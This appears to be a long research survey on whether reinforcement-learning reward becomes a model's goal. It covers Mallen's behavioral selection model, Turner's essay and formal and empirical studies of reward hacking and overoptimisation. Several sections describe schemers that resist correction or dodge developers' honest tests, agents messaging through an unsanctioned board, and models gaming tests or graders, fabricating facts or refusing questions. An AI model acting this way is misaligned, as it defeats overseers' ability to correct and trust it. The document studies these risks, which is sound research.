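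Mallen argues against very fragmented mixtures of motives. When training introduces a new kind of task, such a mixture has no motive specific to it, while a general motive such as reward-seeking applies immediately, so training strengthens the general motive. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each could be enough, and the general motive would have no advantage.

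Mallen added in May 2026 that the motive behind a reward hack affects what a more capable model would do. A model with a coherent drive for reward could seek it through unprecedented strategies, which a narrow habit tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to produce.

One reader objected that the three categories reveal little about safety, since a pattern in any of them could lead to good or bad behaviour in deployment. A schemer might be protecting good values, and a mixture might turn bad after the model thinks it over. Mallen agreed that this was technically true but thought schemers far more dangerous, because even one with good values would resist correction. The reply seems right about the size of the risk, but it also means that a model's category indicates only how likely the model is to behave in a given way.

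### Developers' tests as a second kind of selection

In the simple graph, reward is the only cause of influence in deployment. Mallen adds another form of selection, developers' testing and retraining before release, so the pattern with the highest reward is not always the one most likely to reach users.

Some patterns are easier to detect than others. In a comment collected in *All of Alex Mallen's Comments + Replies*, Mallen argued that many forms of reward hacking are easy to notice and that companies have a reason to correct them. For reward-seekers, researchers have proposed "honest tests", which credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will respond by retraining it. An influence-seeker, which is a fitness-seeker that wants to remain in the deployed model, should decline, and a schemer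 would have the same reason to do so.

An example with invented figures shows how this changes which models pass the tests. Suppose that a hundred candidate models include 50 with the intended motivation, 40 reward-seekers and 10 schemers. The tests reject 90% of the reward-seekers, 10% of the schemers and none of those with the intended motivation.

| | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
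| Intended motivation | 50 | 50 |
| Reward-seekers | 40 | 4 |
| Schemers | 10 | 9 |
| Share with an unintended motivation | 50% | 21% |
| Schemers as a share of those | 20% | 69% |

The tests do a lot of good overall, but most of the bad models that remain are the more dangerous kind. Rejecting a model does not create a new schemer, but repeatedly retraining models until they pass might, because each round rewards whatever gets through the tests.

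Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) discusses this risk. A reward-seeker trained on honest tests may learn to disbelieve them. A developer who keeps finding misaligned models must choose between releasing one anyway, training against the warning signs, and falling behind competitors. Mallen expects commercial pressure to push some developers toward training against the warning signs.

The tests are also hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward with very long reasoning about what the tester really wanted, and this reasoning could support nearly any reading of its motives. The model may therefore treat an honest offer as another test. If it does, its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the offer.

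### A scaling model of reward-seeking

Mallen's graph identifies patterns that training could favour without predicting which will win. *Physics of RL* tries to work this out for reward-seeking with a small mathematical model. It sorts attempts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward on one type of task is then

J = p·a + (1 − p)·b,

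where p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, a is the average reward with it, and b is the average reward without it. Training increases p when a is greater than b. Both a and b also improve with practice, and each improves faster the more attempts use it.

Suppose p starts at 1%, a at 60% and b at 40%. Reward-seeking has a 20-point advantage, but 99% of the practice goes to the ordinary approach. If the ordinary approach reaches 60% before p has grown much, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking stays rare. Reward-seeking wins on a single type of task if the ordinary approach improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves so quickly with practice that it pulls ahead.

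Training on many types of task can favour reward-seeking. Reasoning about what the grader will reward might be useful in all of them, while a trick for one kind of coding problem might not help with any other. If so, each additional type of task strengthens reward-seeking across all of them, but the model still has to learn ordinary skills one by one. Above some number of task types, reward-seeking becomes dominant. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher that number is, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with up to 10,000 task types of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same general behaviour.

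If this is right, a pattern's expected reward on one task isn't enough to predict its influence even on that task, because that influence also depends on what else is in the training mix. A developer could leave a task and its grader unchanged, add a thousand other tasks, and get a different kind of model.

The result depends on strong assumptions, such as that practice with one kind of reasoning doesn't help with the other, and that every attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all. A reader also pointed out that the model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. *Physics of RL* cites real training runs in which reward-seeking reasoning emerged, but these motivated the model and do not test its prediction about diversity. The paper proposes testing this directly by giving a small language model an advantage from thinking about reward and then varying the number of task types. It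 leaves open whether a reward-seeker would behave well in new situations.

### Starting tendencies and luck

Critics of the view can point to models that ignore large rewards within their reach. Mallen accepts this, and treats selection as only one part of the prediction. The other part is how likely a pattern was to form anyway, which Mallen compares to a prior in Bayesian statistics. Roughly,

final odds = starting odds × effect of selection.

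If one pattern starts out a thousand times less likely than another, and selection favours it a hundredfold, it is still ten times less likely at the end.

Mallen lists several influences on the starting odds, which favour different motivations. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers. However, a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for reward, a step that a fitness-seeker can skip. A schemer might even turn into a reward-seeker if the part of it that would act differently is never used and gradually disappears. Developers can raise the odds of the motivation they want by describing it to the model at length. Mallen doesn't say how large these effects are. One reader objected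 that counting possible goals is not a valid argument without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn, and this objection seems good.

A behaviour's initial probability matters most when it is so low that the behaviour never occurs in training. Mallen thinks that many current models finish training without trying reward hacks that would have been rewarded. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests the general point with a task in which the model sometimes does better by switching from a key, which usually works, to a hammer. When the starting model switched in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, it did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. Training reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key. When switching was less rare at the start, the result depended partly on luck, and the same starting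 model could succeed with one number of attempts per round and fail with another.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows how a head start works when the behaviour does occur. In a standard simple model, each action has a score that determines its probability, and every update changes the score in proportion to

(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward).

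Suppose an honest solution earns 0.8 on average, a hack earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If the agent begins with 20% honest solutions, 1% hacks and 79% failures, the average reward is 0.17. The upward push on each behaviour is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.20 × 0.63 = 0.126 for honest solutions and 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.008 for hacks. Training therefore strengthens the honest solution about fifteen times as much as the hack, even though the hack earns a higher reward.

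Honest solutions lose this advantage once the failures have gone. When the agent produces 99% honest solutions and 1% hacks, the average reward is 0.802, slightly more than an honest solution earns. Hacks then become more frequent, and with enough training they replace honest solutions. So a developer could get an honest agent by stopping early or a hacking agent by continuing, even though the reward for each behaviour stays the same throughout. In real training, which learns from small samples, a chance hack early on can also make this shift happen sooner.

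When two patterns earn the same reward, the formula reinforces the more common one more strongly. Geodesic proves that, in the idealised version, the ratio of the more common pattern to the less common one keeps growing as long as some worse alternative remains. Expected reward therefore can't predict which one gains more influence. If one pattern is an honest wish to help and the other is a wish to look helpful, training can settle on either, with the same reward curve.

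Mallen concedes more to a stronger version of this objection, called path dependence, in which each change to the model depends heavily on earlier changes. For example, a model might try a hack early in training, get caught a few times and never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. The causal graph shows one typical episode, so it can't represent such a long history. Mallen thinks path dependence is somewhat plausible and that, if it is common, the behavioral selection model won't be much help.

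### Change after release

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where Mallen published the model, raised a different problem. Capable AI systems may reflect on their own motivations, and Habryka expects this reflection to be among the main things that shape those motivations. Mallen agreed, and wrote in 2026 that reflection might be the dominant cause.

Reward-seekers may be especially prone to it. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers a model that has always aimed for reward and then finds strong evidence that nobody is computing one. It might assume it could still be in training, fall back on its other motives, or start to reason about what to aim for, and the result would be hard to predict. Mallen suspects that long-term goals would tend to win, because a model with a long-term goal has much more reason to protect it and pass it on than a model that cares only about its current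 reward.

Motives can also spread between copies of a model through shared memory, shared code or the internet, which Mallen calls cultural selection. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler on the social network X for a time, which Mallen attributes to a chance trait that spread during deployment. Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI experiment had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, although they were meant to be isolated from one another.

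A dangerous motive might therefore be too rare to appear in training or testing and still become common later. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (May 2026), Mallen called this the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. The proposed fix for the graph replaces "influence through deployment" with influence at a particular moment, and adds every cause that operates up to then. For a model that has been running for months with a shared memory, those causes include what its copies have written to one another, which was never scored in training. Mallen therefore recommends auditing models for as long as they are in use.

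## The view that reward strengthens the reasoning that produced it

Mallen, who asks which patterns would do most to keep themselves in the model, borrowed the rubbish-grabbing pattern from Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner used it to make a different argument, that training tends to strengthen whatever the network was computing when it earned the reward.

The essay's two main claims are that an agent trained by reinforcement learning probably won't come to value reward above everything else, and that a reward does not express how good an outcome is. For Turner, a reward of 1 for a tidy room only determines how the algorithm adjusts the network, not what a tidy room is worth. The effect of that adjustment depends on what the network was doing at the time. Developers already use reward to adjust behaviour when they give a robot points for moving towards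 the bin, a step that nobody values in itself.

### The robot and the button

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm. Pressing the button therefore strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which has no overtones of pleasure.

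Now suppose that the robot works out what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, but it has no obvious reason to want that. No thought about the button has ever led to a reward, so training has not strengthened any. If the robot is mainly disposed to put rubbish away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into a button-presser and less rubbish would reach the bin. (Quintin Pope, who helped to develop the argument, remarks that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. That would be a bid for control rather than for reward, which is not much comfort.)

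If the robot had put rubbish away while thinking "this will get the button pressed", the reward would have strengthened that thought too. A robot that bumped into the button early in training would also become more likely to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee that effect. Turner therefore accepts that training could produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He denies that training must produce one and thinks it probably won't, though he expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward.

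### What expected reward leaves out

Suppose two robots each put away 90% of the rubbish in training, always with a supervisor in the room. The computation behind the successes tracks rubbish in one robot and whether the supervisor looks pleased in the other. Tidying has the same expected reward for both, but the robots may behave very differently in an empty building.

In symbols, if c is the computation that led to a behaviour B on a given occasion, then

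E[R | B] = Σ P(c | B) · E[R | B, c],

where the sum runs over the possible computations. The total can be the same for very different values of P(c | B), which is how often each computation was responsible. On Turner's view, expected reward therefore reveals nothing about deployment until one knows which computations earned it. That is a little too strong, because both robots would go on tidying rooms that have a supervisor in them. Where deployment closely resembles training, the possible computations mostly lead to the same actions, and a developer can get by without knowing which one is at work.

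Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking a given series of rewards will produce. As one researcher replied, nobody knows in any detail which rewards produce which thinking, so it is unclear how to use this advice to improve a reward function.

### Training as a search for high scores

Many readers objected that developers use reinforcement learning because it finds policies that score well. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a trained policy does not necessarily act to maximise reward. But it points out that the people who design the algorithms do pursue reward, and keep the methods that deliver more of it.

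Turner answers, first, that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that wants it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people do not treat descendants as their main aim. Turner's second answer is that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

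The evolutionary comparison is fairly weak evidence, since much besides a search for high reward shapes human desires. A critic commenting on the original essay pointed out that the argument about red objects needs reward and task completion to coincide perfectly, which they rarely do. Suppose that the person with the button can't see under the rug, and presses it whenever the floor looks clear. A robot that aims for the button press can sweep rubbish under the rug when the bin is far away, and will get slightly more reward than a robot that aims to put rubbish in the bin. If the robot understands its situation well enough, one would therefore expect training to move it towards aiming for reward rather than aiming to do the task.

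Turner responds that training may never reach the highest-scoring policy. The theorems that guarantee convergence on that policy assume, roughly, that the agent tries everything. If they applied to people, Turner argues, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it. Real agents leave most options untried, as when models almost never switched to the hammer. A robot could therefore remain honest because it never discovered that it could sweep things under the rug. This argument is weaker once the robot has done so by accident a few times and been rewarded for it.

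### Models that already know about reward

In 2022 Turner also argued that an agent already has other aims by the time it can think about reward. A robot, for example, learns about rubbish long before it could form the idea of a reward signal. When asked why an early agent wouldn't think "if I put this away, I'll get a reward", Turner replied that it might as well think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue".

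That reply works for a robot trained from scratch, but not for a language model, whose pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning. Its first attempts can therefore include thoughts about reward, which training can strengthen if the attempts succeed. Turner conceded this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025), and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that models may have learned the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and then imitate it.

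Turner argues that recent cases of reward hacking do not refute the rest of the 2022 position. When a coding agent special-cases its tests, it has found an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, which Turner calls specification gaming. A reward optimizer would try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the function that computes it. When Anthropic gradually encouraged a Claude model to do that, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

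The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. A reader of the December essay mentioned an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. The timer may not have been the reward itself, but the AI interfered with a measurement and left the task undone, which is close to what Turner said training would not usually produce.

Højmark and colleagues have since measured something close to the disputed tendency. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. In the first set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second, the preferences are reversed. If the copies follow the grader, the first will use more list comprehensions than the second, and if they follow the leadership, it will use fewer. They repeated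 this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The models followed the grader's preference more at the late stages than at the early ones. When the articles gave conflicting preferences to two other authorities, the models' preference between them stayed comparatively flat and near zero.

So reinforcement learning seems to have made this model more responsive specifically to its beliefs about the grader. In a separate example, a version of a model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Turner defines a reward optimizer by this choice of reward over task completion, but one example does not show that a model makes it reliably. The measurement also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that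 uses approval to get something else. Turner's and Mallen's views can both explain the trend. On Turner's view, it arose because thoughts about the grader were already present when rewards arrived, and on Mallen's, because those thoughts led to higher scores.

Writers also disagree about which algorithms the argument covers. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning through a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Some agents predict the consequences of their actions and choose the action with the highest predicted reward, and it is hard to deny that these agents aim at reward. A related objection is that people plan in a similar way, so a language model that learned to imitate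 them might do the same, even if its later training used only policy gradients.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, later added that reward-seeking is entirely compatible with its basic point. The essay refutes the idea that trained agents want reward by definition. Experiments are needed to find out how many come to want it in practice, and the results from language models increasingly count against Turner's original expectation.

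### Right actions for wrong reasons

Other readers thought there was little new in the essay. Researchers were already studying goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns an aim that fits the training situations and keeps pursuing it in situations where it doesn't fit, like the agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin. In his footnotes, Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with the observation that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on the same problem, included an account of deceptive models, and one of its authors replied that this account made no sense unless training strengthens computations that a model already has.

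This seems historically right, and Turner probably overstated how few people had understood the point. But in the usual stories of misgeneralisation, the learned aim helps to earn the reward, as when an agent that aims to run right reaches the coin. Turner's account also allows training to strengthen a thought that contributed nothing, provided that it was present when the reward came. That possibility had received less attention.

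### Written reasoning and internal computation

Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes "the reasoning that led to an action" ambiguous. It could mean the text on the page or the computation inside the network that produced the text. A reader of a later experiment, in which training on honest solutions made a model cheat more because many of them came with reasoning about the tests, argued that it supported two claims unequally:

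- What a model writes on the way to its answer affects how it will behave in new situations.
- Why the model wrote those words, in the sense of what went on inside it, also affects how it will behave.

The claim about written reasoning follows almost directly from how training works. The reasoning is part of the model's output, and the usual update makes all of a successful output more likely, including any paragraph that had no effect on what followed.

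The claim about internal computation doesn't follow so easily, because an update changes the weights in whatever way most readily makes the same words more likely. That change need not strengthen the computation that produced them. Suppose a simple robot decides whether to grab by adding up the weighted signals from two detectors, one for rubbish and one for blue walls. The rubbish detector has a weight of 2 and the blue-wall detector has a weight of 0, so wall colour has no effect. The robot grabs a can in a blue room and earns an above-average reward. Since both detectors were active, a standard update raises both weights by the same amount, to 2.1 and 0.1, say, and so strengthens a computation that played no part in the action.

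Turner accepts a version of this. Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but Turner withdrew that wording in November 2022, saying it was not true in general. The revised essay describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Existing causes do have some advantage in real networks. In a network with several layers, an update changes a detector's internal workings only to the extent that the detector already affects the output, so the blue-wall detector would at first gain a little weight but would not get better at detecting blue. Training in rooms of many colours would also separate the two detectors, since only the rubbish detector would be active at every success. Turner likewise expects training to build on what a network already does, as an animal that runs from wolves might learn from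 one frightening bear to run from anything large and furry. The reader who distinguished the two claims thought the claim about internal computation was probably largely true, though less certain than the other.

This view is hard to test because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and that what it writes often does not match what it does. Even an explicit line such as "to get a higher reward, I should do this" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AIs talk in stories. Researchers could test the view properly by taking two models that write the same words for different internal reasons, rewarding them identically, and seeing whether they diverge. But they would first need a reliable way to find out why a model wrote something.

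### Where Turner and Mallen part

Turner and Mallen agree that a high reward doesn't make a behaviour good, and that it tends to strengthen whatever the algorithm credits for the reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen treats the prediction of reward-seekers and Turner's view that reward shapes patterns in a network as justified for the same reason, since both describe agents that would score well.

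Mallen and Turner disagree about a pattern that would score well but has not yet been rewarded. With Mallen's causal graph, one can work out that a robot motivated to get the button pressed would use the rug, and conclude that training favours this motivation over the motivation to fill the bin. The robot's history matters only because it sets the starting odds of each motivation. For Turner, the outcome depends mostly on that history, because each reward changes what the robot will think about next, and therefore what the next reward can strengthen. A robot that has put rubbish in the bin ten thousand times may no longer consider anything else, and if it notices the rug, it may avoid it for the same reason that it avoids the button.

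To distinguish between the two positions, a researcher could train many copies of an agent with the same reward function. Half would have the rug in the room from the start, and the rest would get it late in training. Training would then continue until the agents' behaviour stopped changing. If nearly all the copies ended up using the rug, comparing expected rewards would have been enough to predict the result. If the late group kept using the bin, predicting the result would also have required knowing what each copy was doing when it received its earlier rewards.

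## The view that reward is a proxy that optimisation can separate from its purpose

A cleaning robot can earn reward by sweeping rubbish under the rug, because the person who presses the reward button can't see it there. Whether a robot ever tries this may depend on its history, as Turner argues. Another line of research sets history and motives aside and examines which gaps between the reward and the intended outcome are harmless, and how hard a developer can optimise a flawed reward before the intended outcome gets worse. It represents the intended outcome as a number, the true reward, which the developer usually cannot observe during training.

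### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let P(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and T(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

P(π′) > P(π) but T(π′) < T(π).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies as equal when one has a higher true reward.

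"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because any choice of rooms with a higher proxy reward than another is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the proxy without making it hackable as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing kept in.

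This changes once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, every other day, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders, so the proxy that passed the test before now fails it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not remove the problem. The result matters for language models because they give each response a probability, which training changes by small amounts.

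The theorem does not cover finite lists of policies. For any such list with real differences between the policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. A developer choosing which of ten finished chatbots to release has a finite list, but the proxy they use may still be hackable.

The definition is very strict, since a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, including policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, yet that possibility counts against a dishwashing reward. They stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before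 deployment.

### Kinds of misspecification

In the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked at how often flawed proxies do harm. They wrote nine of them for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The flaws were of three kinds:

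- **Misweighting:** the proxy has the right aims but the wrong balance between them, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration.
- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures too small an area, such as speeds on the highway alone, which can push congestion onto local streets.

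They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose, and in four of those five the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, a self-driving car controlled by a small network merged onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination. Extrapolating the trend from the small networks would not have predicted this change.

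The other four proxies did not cause this harm. In Riverraid, for example, a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting worked well, because a plane that survives longer also passes more checkpoints and scores more points.

The idea of a true reward is hard to apply to the insulin task because researchers have chosen different ones. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, from the perspective of a patient who struggles to pay. Later researchers used the same simulator with the two roles reversed, so a policy that counts as reward hacking in one version counts as intended behaviour in the other.

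### Correlation under the base policy

Most of the proxies that Pan and colleagues checked were positively correlated with the true reward, but reward hacking still occurred. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this fact in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a measure that tracks what they want under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. For example, among human drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes.

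Their definition starts from a base policy, which for a language model is usually the model before it is optimised for the proxy. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This standard is more forgiving than unhackability, because a policy that gains some true reward, but less than it could have, does not count as reward hacking.

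Even a high correlation can be misleading. Suppose that a base model's responses to a prompt are as follows.

| Share of responses | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | −1 |

The average proxy reward is 0.515 and the average true reward is 0.485. Both have a variance of about 0.270, and their covariance is 0.475 − 0.515 × 0.485, or about 0.225. The correlation is 0.225 / 0.270, or about 0.83. The proxy reward equals the true reward for 99 responses in 100, but the response with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true reward.

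Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what happens to the true reward. Let G_P be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G_T the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G_T ≥ (1/r) · ( G_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The last term, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, averaging these ratios over the new policy's responses, and subtracting 1. It is zero if the policies are identical. A policy that always gives the 1% response makes that response 100 times more likely, so its divergence is 99.

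In tasks with many steps, comparing a policy with the base policy has to cover the situations each one reaches as well as its choices in them. An insulin policy that gives slightly less than the base policy at every dose differs little from it at any single decision, but after a few days the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range.

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The table shows best-of-n sampling applied to the example, with the bound converted back to the original scale.

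| Responses drawn | Proxy reward | True reward | Lowest true reward the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 5 | 1.019 | 0.872 | 0.754 |
| 30 | 1.260 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 100 | 1.634 | −0.268 | −0.326 |
| No limit | 2.000 | −1.000 | −1.144 |

At first, drawing more responses mostly avoids the zeros. The true reward peaks at five draws, when the bad response wins about 5% of the time. At thirty draws, the bad response wins 26% of the time, and the true reward drops just below its starting level. The bound drops below the starting level at the same point, so a developer who knew the correlation could have stopped in time.

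Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation:

G_T ≥ r · G_P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G_P²).

For a policy that always picks the top response, the sharper bound gives the exact fall of 2.9 standard deviations, while the older one allows a fall of up to 3.1. However, both bounds guarantee an improvement under the same condition, that G_P exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²). The sharper bound therefore gives a tighter bound on the size of the gain but doesn't let a developer optimise any further before losing the guarantee.

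Both bounds also require the new policy to avoid any action that the base policy would never take. The correlation contains no information about such actions, so their true reward could be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw's method still reached some situations that the base policy never visits, because the method had estimated the distance poorly.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, optimising the proxy without a penalty left the true reward below the base policy's in all five environments. They then subtracted a penalty for distance from the base policy from the proxy reward. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the best penalties achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward itself, but in the pandemic task only about a fifth. With a language model, the true reward was 16.4 for the base policy, 9.2 without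 a penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty. The penalty that developers normally use, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, did almost as well at 16.8. The penalised results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by looking at the true reward, something a developer usually can't do.

### Overoptimisation curves

The rise and fall in the best-of-n table has been familiar since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model took the place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the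 Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

d · (α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
d · (α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also led to higher gold scores.

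Gao and colleagues distinguish between a proxy that overstates an improvement and one whose optimisation lowers the true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in the proxy comes from the noise, but the true reward keeps rising. When the noise has the same variance as the true reward, half of the gain is real. The true reward falls only if its relationship with the proxy changes, typically because optimisation has reached responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a proxy that learned "longer is better" will keep rewarding length beyond it.

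A flawed proxy need not produce a peak in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n sampling picks the best of the sampled responses. With other proxies, the true reward can fall from the start. A peak can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences.

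### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments have found both plateaus and steep falls. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against proxies from the same two families. They calculated how much of the proxy gain the gold score failed to match:

unmatched share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score).

After 600 steps this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing. In one run it had been 7% at step 50. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. No hacking took place by Laidlaw's definition.

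Some behaviours changed sharply even though the average stayed level. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about non-existent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to replies that explained how to look something up. A Llama model trained on it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

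Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion did not become more common. The gold models penalised such replies heavily, while the proxies scored them about the same as replies that resisted the suggestion. The proxies overrated agreement, but they gave it no extra reward, so training would not be expected to increase it. Expected reward was therefore a fair guide to which bad behaviours would become more common.

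The falls were larger in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a cheap language model marking each answer against a checklist. Every 20 steps, a stronger model marked answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical set, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science set, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A judge that was merely too strict or too lenient would have shifted its whole curve up or down, so this cannot explain why one curve fell while the other rose.

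Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each step, so that no single item was a fixed target. With half the items left out, performance on the science set fell by 16.4 points.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning experiment in which the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed close to zero throughout training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Of 320 questions, the model answered 141 correctly before training but incorrectly by the end, and only 4 changed from incorrect to correct. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

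Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of feedback allows a developer to go. If M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) ).

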